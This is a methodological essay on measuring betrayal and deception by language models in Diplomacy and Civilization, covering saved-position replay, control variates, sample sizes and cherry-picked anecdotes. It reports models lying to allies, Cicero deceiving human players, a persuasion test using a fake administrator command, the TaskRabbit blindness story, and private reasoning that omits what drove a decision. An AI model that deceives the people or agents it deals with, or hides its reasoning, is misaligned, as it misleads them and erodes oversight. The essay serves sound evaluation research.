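The easiest way to save money is to stop games early. Ending a Diplomacy game in 1910 instead of 1925 removes the last 30 of its 50 turns, which have the longest prompts. It also removes any later betrayals. Suppose model A betrays an ally by the end of 1910 in 25% of games and only after 1910 in another 5%, while model B does so in 10% and 40%. B betrays allies in more games than A when games run to 1925 (50% to 30%), but in fewer when they stop in 1910 (10% to 25%).

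An earlier ending can also change how the models play, so a shortened game can't be treated as the first part of a full one. Duffy and colleagues tell each model in its prompt what year the game ends. A model told that the game will stop in 1910 may attack its ally in 1909, when the ally has little time left to retaliate.

Using small models as opponents saves even more. This cut the cost of an o3 game from about $83 to $12.50, but the results then show how o3 treats much weaker players.

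Cutting negotiation from three rounds to one would remove two of the five replies per turn. But if England proposed a joint attack in the only round, France couldn't accept before both had to write their orders, so most of the recorded promises would be unanswered proposals. An offer and an answer need at least two rounds, and a reply to a counteroffer needs a third.

### Leaving the tactics to ordinary software

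In *Vox Deorum*, Chen and colleagues instead had the language model make only the large decisions in Civilization V, played with Vox Populi, a player-made modification that improves the game's built-in AI. Each turn, the language model reads a report on the game and chooses which kind of victory to pursue, its economic and military priorities, and the next technology and policy. The built-in AI then moves the units, fights the battles and decides what each city produces. A player may have 10 cities and 50 units, and the researchers estimate that having the model control each one would take at least ten times as many requests.

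The experiment consisted of 2,327 complete games on a very small map with four players. The built-in AI always controlled three of them. The fourth player's strategy came from the built-in AI in 919 games, GPT-OSS-120B in 983 and GLM-4.6 in 425. The software assigned the players' civilizations at random from a set of 43. The models had a simple prompt and almost no memory, since they received only the current position, recent events and their last decision with its rationale.

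All three versions survived about equally long and won about equally often. After adjusting for the civilization played, GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.65 percentage points below the built-in AI's (*p* = 0.182) and GLM-4.6's was 1.61 points below (*p* = 0.534). Chen and colleagues call these results statistically tied, but the 95% interval for GPT-OSS-120B runs from about 6.5 points worse to 1.2 points better. Even with more than 900 games on each side, a difference had to be at least 5.6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

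The differences in style were much larger. The share of the game GPT-OSS-120B spent pursuing conquest was 44 percentage points higher than the built-in AI's, and its victories were 31.5 points more likely to come by conquest. The built-in AI changed strategy 51.6 times per 100 turns, compared with 34.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 13.9 for GLM-4.6. Chen and colleagues noticed that when the models were losing, they sometimes switched to a strategy meant for winning wars, which hastened their defeat.

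This setup costs less than $1 per game and is an excellent way to study strategy, but it can't measure betrayal. The model only adjusts numbers that make the game's built-in AI more or less inclined to fight, make friends or deceive. It can't declare war or propose a treaty itself. If the built-in AI attacks a friendly neighbor, the model may have adjusted the numbers to cause the attack, or it may have raised one several turns earlier without predicting the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in AI may start a war before the model is ready for one.

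A study of alliances would need the opposite division of labor. The language model could negotiate and decide which agreements to keep, while ordinary software turned each decision into legal orders. In Diplomacy, this would also prevent most of the mistyped orders that look like broken promises.

### Replaying a saved position

Instead of making whole games cheaper, researchers can replay only the part that interests them. Duffy and colleagues call their version Critical State Analysis. It works as follows:

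1. The researchers save one moment of a game, or construct one, including the position, the players' ratings of each other and their diaries.
2. They choose one thing to vary, such as an instruction in the prompt.
3. They load the saved moment and let the models play a single phase.
4. They record the messages, ratings or orders, discard the result and load the same moment again.
5. After 30 to 120 replays of each version, they compare the results.

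One replay uses about 1/80 of the tokens of a full game that runs to 1930, so 120 replays use about as many as one and a half full games. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of a 120-replay experiment at under $10. Every replay starts from the same seat, history and opponents, so none of these can cause a difference between the versions.

They used this method to improve their prompts, with Devstral-Small playing every country. Leaving past orders out of the prompt raised the share of orders that succeeded. Adding an explanation of support orders with 12 examples also helped, but mainly with ordinary moves, and it had little effect on support orders. Testing these changes in full games would have been slow and expensive.

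Their persuasion experiment began in the spring of 1920, with every other country rating Turkey as an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve these ratings by one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake command made to look like an order from the system's administrator. Each model that played Turkey had 20 trials per method, each lasting one phase of negotiation. An attempt succeeded if another country changed its rating from "enemy" to anything better.

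Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved almost nothing without the fake command. Duffy and colleagues report success rates of 31% for the fake command and 11% for lies. They also say the fake command succeeded about as often as the best of the other methods, though it changed the ratings more than twice as much. The success rates are consistent with that claim only if apologies succeeded nearly 31% of the time or the percentages measure something else.

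Each trial involved six other countries, but their responses may be related because they all dealt with the same Turkey. If the 11% came from one model's 20 trials, its standard error would be 2.9 points if the responses were independent and 7.0 points if all six countries always responded alike. The experiment also collected only ratings, with no orders afterward, so it doesn't show whether the countries that changed their ratings would have stopped attacking.

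The starting position is also unclear. The main text describes Turkey as the persuader, but the appendix names France, and the published prompt describes a country with four centers in a central position, which doesn't fit either country well.

### One position is still one position

Researchers learn only about one position by replaying it, however many times they do so. Suppose a model betrays its ally half the time on average, but its rate varies between positions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After 120 replays of one position, the standard error is 4.2 points for the model's rate in that position, but about 20 points for its average over all positions. Spreading the 120 replays evenly over ten positions reduces the standard error for the overall average to 7.6 points, and spreading them over 40 positions reduces it to 5.2.

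The positions should come from different games, because two positions from the same game share most of their history. Researchers can take them from finished games in an earlier benchmark, without paying to run new ones.

Researchers also choose which positions to replay, and an obvious choice, a dramatic moment, can bias the results. Suppose a model betrays its ally 60% of the time in half of all positions and 10% of the time in the other half, for an average of 35%. If researchers replay only positions where it betrayed its ally in the original game, about six out of seven will come from the 60% half, and the model will betray its ally in about 53% of the replays. To avoid this, they can set a rule in advance, such as including every fall turn in which the focal player could capture an ally's center, and draw at random from the positions that fit.

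Replaying a position with a different model creates another problem, because the new model inherits a diary it didn't write and promises it didn't make. If the original model promised not to attack France and the new one attacks, it breaks another model's promise, which may not be the same as breaking its own. Starting the replay before the negotiation and continuing through the orders lets each model make its own promises and then keep or break them. The replay still won't show whether the victim retaliates unless the researchers pay to run several more turns.

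### Scoring every turn of a game

CivBench V gets more information from complete games by estimating each player's chance of winning on every turn. Chen and colleagues collected 307 eight-player games involving seven language models. They trained seven estimators on these games and another 244 without language models. Their preferred estimator is a neural network that compares all eight players' technology, economy, military and other features on a given turn.

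Each game is scored by averaging each player's estimated chances of winning, with later turns given more weight, and comparing that average with the strongest player's. The scores are adjusted for the civilization played, and those from all the games are converted into ratings.

The researchers validated the estimates in three ways. First, they tested whether the estimates predict the winner in games the estimator had not trained on. When comparing a random turn of an eventual winner with a random turn of an eventual loser, the estimator gives the winner the higher chance of winning 86.5% of the time. The game's own score ranks the winner higher 82.5% of the time and is a poor guide to any victory other than conquest. The estimates also become more accurate as the game goes on.

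Second, Chen and colleagues examined which features affect the estimates. As expected, falling behind in technology lowered a player's estimated chance of winning. Military features had little influence, even in games that ended in conquest. They suggest this is because the game's score already includes military strength and because it is hard to tell from a single turn how a war is going.

Third, they compared the ratings from the seven estimators, which correlated at 0.925 on average. This is the weakest of the three checks, because all seven were trained on the same games and could share errors.

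The ratings place the best language models level with the built-in AI, at about 1500. A version of that AI with most of its strategic decisions disabled scored 1339, so the ratings can detect a difference in strategy. Giving the models summaries written by a small model cut the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5's seat from $52 to $36 per game, but Sonnet's rating fell by 99 points. The same change raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points, so using summaries to save money would have distorted a comparison between the two.

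Estimates of a player's chance of winning on each turn of a game are not independent results, because a player with a large lead on turn 200 will usually still have it on turn 201. Some ratings settled after 20 to 30 games, but others took 50 to 60. Qwen-3.5 started at about 1550, fell to 1450 after 20 games and ended near 1425, so stopping early would have placed it above the built-in AI instead of well below. In 26.5% of the games used to build the estimators, the player who looked strongest overall did not win. The researchers correct the scores in these games to put the winner first.

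### Pairing games and subtracting luck

When researchers compare two models, they can play the games in pairs with the same map, seat and opponents. If a single game's score has standard deviation σ and the scores within a pair have correlation *r*, the variance of the average difference over *n* pairs is

2σ²(1 − *r*)/*n*.

With a standard deviation of 7 points and 20 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points if the correlation within pairs, *r*, is 0, and 1.6 points if it is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of games would.

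Pairing should work well in Civilization V, where the choice of civilization alone raised the win rate by as much as 31.7 points or lowered it by as much as 19.0 in *Vox Deorum*. It probably helps less in Diplomacy if every pair uses the same seat and opponents, because the games then differ only through the models' choices and soon diverge. Nobody has reported the correlation between paired full-press games.

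Another method, called control variates, subtracts luck from each result. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, explain it as follows. Suppose *v* is the result of a game and *w* is some other quantity whose true average, ω, is known. The adjusted result is

*v* − *c*(*w* − ω),

where *c* is a constant. If *w* was above average in a game and usually rises with the result, the formula lowers the result to compensate. The adjustments average out to zero, so they introduce no bias. With the best choice of *c*, the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between *v* and *w*. A correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of the variance.

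Bakhtin and colleagues used a version of this in 2021 when their program DORA played the two-player variant of Diplomacy against people. DORA calculates probabilities for its possible orders each turn and chooses among them at random, so that opponents can't predict it. Suppose it guards Paris with probability 60% and Marseilles with 40%, and the opponent attacks Marseilles. DORA estimates its chance of winning at 70% if it guarded Marseilles and 40% if it guarded Paris, for a weighted average of 52%. If it guarded Marseilles, it was lucky by 18 points, so the researchers subtract 18 points from its final result. If it guarded Paris, they add 12.

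DORA's score of 73% as France had a standard error of 12 points. The adjusted score was 66% with a standard error of 7 points. Since (12/7)² is about 2.9, the adjustment improved precision as much as playing almost three times as many games would have. But a standard error estimated from 13 games is itself rough, and in the researchers' informal test matches, the adjustment only halved the variance, which is equivalent to playing twice as many games. The researchers had committed to the method before they assembled the final results.

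Poker researchers have taken this idea furthest with AIVAT, a method that subtracts the luck of the cards and of the choices made by any player whose strategy is known. It also averages over other hands that such a player could have held, since the opponents couldn't see that player's cards and would have acted the same way. *AIVAT* (2016) reports a standard deviation one third as large, so researchers need about a tenth of the data. *PokerSkill* (2026) applied AIVAT to language models and reduced the variance about 30-fold, which made 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000.

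Most of this gain would not carry over to full-press Diplomacy. The game has no cards or dice, so the only luck to subtract comes from the players' own choices. DORA computes the probability of each order it might give, but a language model usually reasons at length first, and its harness records only the final order. Researchers could estimate the probabilities by asking the model for orders in the same position many times, but this would cost more. They would also need a good estimate of each player's chance of winning, which is harder to get when seven players can talk to each other.

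The number of players may also matter. Kim and Sandholm cite an earlier method that subtracts only the luck of the cards. It reduced the standard deviation by up to 62% in one form of two-player poker, equivalent to playing about seven times as many hands, but by only 18% in the six-player form, equivalent to about one and a half times as many.

Kim and Sandholm also show that the method can produce badly wrong results if the formula it uses to estimate how good each position is has been tuned on the data being evaluated. They deliberately tuned the formula on the same 10,000 poker hands they were evaluating. One version showed all the players winning huge amounts from each other, which is impossible. With other versions, they could make the same player appear to be either winning or losing. Researchers therefore have to choose the formula before they see the results.

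### What helps with betrayal rates

Several of these methods help measure only win rates and scores, not behavior such as betrayal, because they remove luck from a game's outcome. If England breaks its promise to France and wins thanks to a lucky guess, AIVAT can adjust England's result for that luck, but it doesn't change how the broken promise is measured.

| Method | Win rates and scores | Betrayal rates |
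|---|---|---|
| Saved-position replay | No, because the game stops after one phase | Yes, for the positions replayed |
| Chances of winning on every turn | Yes | Only to identify promises worth breaking |
| Paired games | Yes | Yes, if the shared start makes betrayal similarly tempting |
| Control variates and AIVAT | Yes, if the probabilities of choices are known | No |

Researchers could improve the denominator of a betrayal rate by using estimated chances of winning to identify which promises were tempting to break. Before the players reveal their orders, researchers could estimate England's chance of winning if it keeps a promise and if it breaks it, and count the promise as tempting if breaking it raises that chance by more than a set amount. The estimator would have to account for the damage to England's reputation, which an estimator trained on no-press games can't do.

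In principle, researchers could also design a control variate for betrayals, using a quantity that rises and falls with the number of betrayals and has a known average. The number of tempting opportunities to betray an ally is related to betrayal, but nobody knows its true average. A model also creates some of these opportunities by moving its armies toward an ally's border, so adjusting for them would remove part of the behavior under study.

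Asking a model for its orders ten times at each decision, and playing only one of the answers, would show how often it would have kept or broken each promise. This would make the estimated betrayal rate more precise, but only by reducing the variation within games. In the earlier example of eight games with an intraclass correlation of 0.20, removing all of that variation would lower the standard error from 8.2 points to 7.9, while playing eight more games would lower it to 5.8.

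## Selected stories and flexible analysis

Studies of long games usually publish a few quotations along with their scores, and readers tend to remember the quotations. A full-press game of Diplomacy produces far too many messages to print, so researchers have to choose which ones to quote. An episode chosen because it was funny or alarming is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

### How an episode becomes a character trait

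Suppose a researcher reads the logs of 100 games and finds one in which a model playing Italy promised friendship to Austria while setting a date in its diary for an attack on Vienna. The researcher quotes the exchange in an article, an editor writes a headline calling the model ruthless, and other people cite the headline.

An event with a 2% chance of happening in any one game will happen at least once in about 87% of studies with 100 games (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and 33% of studies with 20. Finding one case in 100 games is compatible with a true rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%.

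The researcher was also looking for events other than false friendship. Suppose 30 kinds of event, such as a forged message, a revenge attack or a sacrifice for an ally, would make a good story, and each has an independent 2% chance of happening in a game. The chance of at least one is then 45% in a single game and 95% in a set of five, so almost any study can produce a vivid story, whatever the models are like.

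Which model the story is about also depends on chance. Suppose seven equally ruthless models play 100 games together, and a particular kind of treachery has a 2% chance of happening in each game. The chance that it happens exactly once is 27%. In that case, only one model looks ruthless, even though all seven are equally so.

### Every's schemers and peacemakers

In June 2025, Every launched its AI Diplomacy livestream with an article about how the models had played. The article reported that the most successful models had learned to lie, deceive and betray, that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, and that Claude often stubbornly chose peace over victory. It treated these differences as signs of the models' personalities.

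The free opening of the article makes these claims without giving the number of games. The project listed 18 models for seven seats per game, so 18 games would give each model only seven appearances on average. An average of 20 appearances would take about 51 games.

Studies that link lying to success also need to measure lies per message, because successful players survive longer and send more messages. If every model lied in one message out of 50 and sent five messages per turn, a player that survived for 50 turns would tell five lies on average. A player eliminated after 15 turns would tell one or two. The winners would look more deceitful even though all the models lied at the same rate.

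In another episode, DeepSeek's R1 told a rival that its fleet would "burn in the Black Sea tonight". Every says the model chose to be aggressive "unprompted". But R1 was playing a game of conquest, and the original prompts that Duffy and colleagues published two months later told models to expand aggressively. If the launch games used similar instructions, the prompt may have contributed to the threat.

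The team at Every soon saw how much a prompt could change a model's apparent character. *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (Every, 2025) describes how more aggressive prompts turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". If the team had published its impressions before changing the prompt, GPT-5 might have become known as a pushover.

The descriptions of o3 and Claude may still be accurate. But Duffy and colleagues later counted broken promises for four other models, so their counts don't test either description.

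### A nuclear strike in Civilization

A nuclear strike makes a dramatic story, but one strike gives only a rough estimate of how often a model launches them. The CivBench VI sample contains eight games of Civilization VI by Claude. If Claude dropped a nuclear bomb on a rival in one of them, its rate would be 12.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 53%. If GPT-5.4 launched no strikes in its own eight games, this would be no evidence that Claude is more warlike, because a single strike would put one model ahead even if both were equally warlike.

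Claude may also have had more opportunities to use nuclear weapons. They require advanced technology in Civilization, and Andrews and colleagues report that Claude was ahead of GPT-5.4 on average by turn 150, mainly because of science. Even if both models were equally willing to use the weapons, the one that built them sooner would probably use them more often. A fair comparison would count only the turns on which a model had a weapon and a target.

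A story can also come from games excluded from the statistics. Before the 23 counted games, the team played 19 development games with much more basic software. A strike in one of those would be a real event, but adding it to Claude's eight counted games would mix two different setups.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a simulation of nuclear crises whose researcher called Claude "a calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini "The Madman". Tactical nuclear weapons were involved in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear war. Because nuclear weapons featured in nearly every game, one quoted launch is little help in deciding which model is most hawkish. Both percentages could come from as few as 21 games (20 and 16 of them). Claude did better in open-ended games than in those with a fixed deadline, so a label based on one format might not fit the other.

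### Was Cicero an expert liar?

The Diplomacy program Cicero is an older case, from 2022. Meta trained it to be "largely honest and helpful" and claimed that it would never intentionally backstab an ally. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of its games with people and concluded that it had become "an expert liar".

In the main example, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England against anyone who did so. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it made the promise, so a later change of plan is an unlikely explanation. A log of the moves that Cicero was planning when it wrote to England would be stronger evidence than the order of the messages.

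This one example is enough to cast serious doubt on the claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab. Park and colleagues also conclude that Cicero was an expert liar and had a "clear pattern" of breaking commitments, but the example can't show either. Two of the three examples they illustrate come from a single game, which Cicero won by a wide margin. In the third, Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by claiming it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues define deception as the *systematic* production of false beliefs, and showing that Cicero did this systematically requires measuring how often it did so.

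Wongkamjan and colleagues later measured such rates in 24 games, in which Cicero filled 99 seats and people filled 69. Cicero won 20 of the games. The third row of the table shows the published counts of broken commitments divided by the number of seats.

| Measure | Cicero | People |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to people that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages to people that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
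| Broken commitments per player per game, to anyone | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Attempts to persuade people that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero looks twice as deceptive as people in the first row, half as deceptive in the second, and about equally deceptive in the third. The second and third rows differ mainly because Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages per game as people did. A researcher who chose among these measures after seeing the results could support any of the three conclusions.

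The first row is the least useful, because people were very bad at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies. The players also knew that a program was taking part and usually worked out which players it controlled, and they may have distrusted it for that reason.

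The commitment counts also have a large error, since only about half of the messages the software flagged were broken commitments. If 70% of Cicero's flagged messages were broken commitments but only 30% of people's were, the rates in the second row would be 0.53% for Cicero and 0.46% for people, so Cicero would have the higher rate instead of people. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence for persuasion is stronger, because the software was correct in 81% of the persuasion cases it flagged.

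Park and colleagues also suggest that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game they quote. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero to see how much communication helped. The most useful kind of message gained a player 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centers. People may be easier to mislead than copies of Cicero, so lies could have helped in the quoted game, but the transcript alone can't show how much.

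The two papers are compatible. Cicero did deceive people, but rarely, and deception was probably not the main reason it won.

### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The best-known ape, a chimpanzee named Washoe, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which observers took to be a phrase she had invented.

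Washoe might instead have been naming the water and then the bird. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they mostly wrote down the impressive pairs of signs. They would have needed to record every pair, including the ones that made no sense, and work out how often an apt pair would appear by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace set out to prove that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, and recorded every session. The recordings showed that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, but it was only a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published these results.

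Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes models have intentions. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

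Studies of games can go wrong in the same ways. A harness that prompts a model for its plans against each rival will elicit hostile plans, much as the chimpanzee Nim's trainers prompted the signs they hoped to see. A count of striking phrases, such as Gemini's "alliance bank" in So Long Sucker, is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the number of games they came from.

The comparison has limits, and Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems improve quickly while chimpanzees do not. If a careful study takes a year, its results may describe models that nobody uses anymore, so publishing an early warning can be reasonable. Experiments with models are also easier to repeat. The Gardners, who raised Washoe, couldn't recreate her first sight of a swan, but a Diplomacy researcher can reload the position before a betrayal 100 times and count how often the model repeats it.

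### What a single case can prove

Researchers who publish one striking case often defend it as an existence proof, meaning that it shows a behavior is possible, however often it occurs. Summerfield and colleagues quote researchers who describe their example of a model's insider trading in exactly these terms. The defense is sound when the question is only whether a behavior is possible. If a company wants to know whether its negotiating agent could ever mislead a supplier, one well-documented case is enough to answer the question and may justify precautions.

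A selected case still has to be interpreted correctly. Summerfield and colleagues compare this problem to judging a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One bad call may be cheating or an honest mistake, and a spectator needs to see more calls to tell which. In Diplomacy, a researcher can rule out some mistakes after a single game by checking the orders and the prompt, but can't tell from them whether the model would betray its ally again in a similar position.

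Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability (whether a model can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to). A model that deceives when told to has the capability. They consider this less dangerous than a propensity, because people can tell an obedient model not to deceive. That is only partly reassuring for games, since the next user may tell the model to deceive.

Transcripts are also a good source of hypotheses. The North Sea episode, for example, suggests that when Cicero has agreed with one player to attack another, it reassures the victim. Someone could test this by finding every joint attack in Cicero's games and counting the victims whom Cicero promised safety after the attackers had agreed. Comparing them with similar players whom nobody planned to attack would show whether Cicero makes such promises more often to its victims. The test should exclude the North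 Sea episode, because it suggested the hypothesis.

### Choosing the analysis afterward

A study without quotations can still be selective, because researchers choose what to measure. Suppose they could define betrayal in three ways, divide it by promises, games or opportunities, include or exclude games that crashed, and stop counting in 1910 or 1925. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible analyses. If two models were identical and the 36 results were independent, at least one difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level 84% of the time. In practice the results would be related, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

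An honest researcher may run only one analysis but choose it because of a pattern in the logs. The calculated *p* value is then too low, because the researcher would have chosen a different analysis if the logs had looked different.

Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, show how much such choices can matter. They repeated Abdelnabi and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, in which six players negotiate over five issues in a construction project. Each player has private scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds, the lead player proposes a final deal, which succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five players, including the two with a veto.

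The table shows how often three models succeeded in each version of the game, with 20 runs per model and version.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Base, reworded | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral-Small beat GPT-4o mini by 25 points in the base game but lost to it by 55 points in game 3. Chance is very unlikely to explain this 80-point swing, which is more than four times its standard error. Researchers who picked one version of the game after seeing the results could put either model ahead. Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not support objective comparisons, but this does not hold for every pair of models, because Qwen2.5-72B beat GPT-4o mini in all five games.

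They also ran those two models on the base game with 16 versions of the prompt. On the main measure, which requires a final deal that satisfies at least five of the six players, Qwen succeeded more often than GPT-4o mini with every version, although they warn that a different prompt could reverse a comparison. But GPT-4o mini proposed a final deal that satisfied all six players in 27 of 320 runs, against 5 of 320 for Qwen, and Qwen was not ahead on this measure with any of the prompts. A researcher could therefore truthfully describe either model as the better negotiator in the base game, depending on which measure they chose.

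GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% across the 16 prompts. Apart from the lowest, the rates varied about as much as chance alone would produce in sets of 20 runs with the same true success rate. The highest-scoring prompt's lead over most of the others would therefore be mostly due to luck.

Some of the choices were hidden in the software. If the lead player's final proposal was unreadable, the original program used that player's last readable one, which inflated the success rate. The program also lowered the lead player's minimum by 10 points, so more deals counted as acceptable. Pollo and colleagues removed both rules.

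The original study also measured how often players leaked their private scores. In the new runs, most leaks came from a software fault. When a model left out the tags around its public answer, the program showed its private notes to everyone. A reader of the transcript might conclude that the model was careless with secrets or revealed them to gain an advantage, when it had only made a formatting mistake.

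Such mistakes also affect judgments about small models. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), a second replication, tests the original claim that models with up to eight billion parameters are unsuitable because they can't follow the game's format. When Pollo and colleagues made their software more tolerant of formatting errors, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 65% of base games, a higher rate than GPT-4o mini's.

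Preregistration, which means publishing the planned analysis before the games begin, limits these choices. Researchers can also report the result under every reasonable definition. Andrews and colleagues did this for their measure of whether models carry out the plans in their Civilization VI diaries, which depends on how long the models have to act:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
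|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

The models rank in the same order under all three time limits, so the choice of ten turns did not produce that order, though it could still be due to chance.

### Using transcripts fairly

Researchers can make quotations more representative by drawing some transcripts at random and reading them in full. If a behavior occurs in a quarter of all games, a random sample of ten has a 94% chance of including at least one example. If the behavior appears in none of the ten, it is probably not typical of the model, even if the researchers have a memorable example from another game.

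A sample needs to be random both when it is selected and after it is processed. Andrews and colleagues selected 35 diary entries from early, middle and late in the games to measure how well models followed their plans. Their labeling software could not process seven of the entries, six of them from GPT-5.4. If those six described unusually complicated plans, their loss may have made GPT-5.4 look better or worse. The researchers didn't choose the entries at random either, and they say the results describe only the plans they analyzed.

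Every quotation should come with a count of how often the behavior occurred and how often it could have, for example: "Claude betrayed an ally in this way in 3 of 40 games, and had a similar opportunity in 22." The caption should give the same figures for the other models, because readers will otherwise assume that the behavior is unique to Claude. Claims about skill also need a comparison with a simple program. In the negotiation benchmark's base game, a program that adjusted the previous proposal until it met the program's own minimum succeeded 63% of the time, more often than GPT-4o mini.

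Researchers who quote a model betraying an ally can also print a counterexample, the most similar position in which it kept an agreement. To test labels such as "hawk" and "madman", they could remove the model names from 30 random transcripts, ten for each of three models, and ask readers to match each one to a label. If readers got only about ten right, as they would by guessing, the labels would not describe any visible difference between the models.

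Released logs let other people check whether a reported story is typical. The CivBench VI dataset on Hugging Face is designed to include the state of the game on every turn, every command and the models' diaries, so a skeptic could search all the games for nuclear strikes and for missed opportunities to launch one. Analysts also need a fixed rule about which games count. Under the rule on the dataset's page, games must have lasted at least ten turns, started properly and not involved reloading earlier saves. The paper requires games to have reached a natural end or the turn limit. A game that crashed on turn 50 could therefore meet the dataset's rule but not the paper's.

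Private notes need the most care, because readers can easily mistake them for candid accounts of why a model acted. Summerfield and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave a model a hint that changed its answer, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. Private notes can therefore omit what led to a decision. They can also contain plans that the model doesn't carry out, as the low scores for following plans in CivBench VI show. If a model playing Italy writes that it will betray Austria next spring, researchers should check how often it carries out such plans, and how often it attacks an ally without having written that it would.

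## Sample sizes and designs for reliable claims about alliances

Committing to an analysis in advance doesn't help much if a study has too few games to answer its question. Before playing any games, researchers can estimate how many they need, as long as they first decide how large a difference they want to detect.

### How many games a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether model A betrays an ally in more games than model B does. They will call the difference statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly that large, random error will push the estimate below the threshold half the time, so the power is only 50%. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth 20% of the time, so for 80% power the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This gives

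*n* = 2.8² × (σ²_A + σ²_B)/δ²,

where *n* is the number of games per model, δ is the true difference, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of a single game's result. For a yes-or-no result that occurs in a share *p* of games, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

If model A betrays an ally in 60% of games and model B in 40%, both variances are 0.24 and the difference is 0.2. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.48/0.04 ≈ 94.1, so each model needs 95 games.

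| Measure | True values | Games per model |
|---|---|---|
| Games with a betrayal | 40% and 60% | 95 |
| Games with a betrayal | 40% and 50% | 385 |
| Games won | 1/7 and 25% | 212 |
| Score in the 2025 Diplomacy benchmark | 3 points apart | 106 |

These figures use a normal approximation and assume that games are independent, that each game gives one result, and that both models play the same number of games. With Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small samples, telling 40% from 60% would take about 107 games per model instead of 95.

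Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many games. For the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

A model would win 1/7 of its games against six equally good players if every game had a winner and the models rotated through the seats. The figure of 212 is for comparing two models whose win rates are both unknown. Testing whether one model wins more often than 1/7 takes only about 97 games, because researchers don't have to measure the 1/7.

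The figure for Diplomacy scores is based on the spreads of o3's and Kimi-K2's scores, about 7.1 and 8.4 points per game. Duffy and colleagues played 20 games with each model, too few to estimate those spreads precisely, so the required number could be anywhere from about 70 to 175 games per model. It also depends on which models are compared. Mistral-Small's and Gemma-3-12B's scores varied so little that about ten games each would be enough to detect a 3-point gap.

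Researchers with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the smallest difference they can reliably detect, which Miller calls the minimum detectable effect. With 20 games per model, it is about 7 points for o3 and Kimi-K2. For the share of games with a betrayal, it is a gap as wide as 30% versus 70%.

### Counting promises instead of games

A single game can contain dozens of promises. Telling a betrayal rate of 35% from one of 51%, roughly the rates for Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2, takes about 150 independent promises per model. Five games with 30 promises each would provide that many only if the promises within each game were independent.

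But promises in the same game tend to be kept or broken together, so the required sample is larger by a factor called the design effect. The table shows the games needed per model for three values of the intraclass correlation. All three values are assumptions, because nobody has published the real one for broken promises in Diplomacy.

| Promises per game | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
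|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 28 | 54 |
| 30 | 5 | 19 | 47 |
| 100 | 2 | 16 | 45 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 15 | 44 |

At a correlation of 0.3, labeling 100 promises per game instead of 30 reduces the number of games needed only from 47 to 45. The figures also assume that every game has the same number of promises. If that number typically varies by half its average, because some players drop out early, the requirement of 19 games rises to 23.

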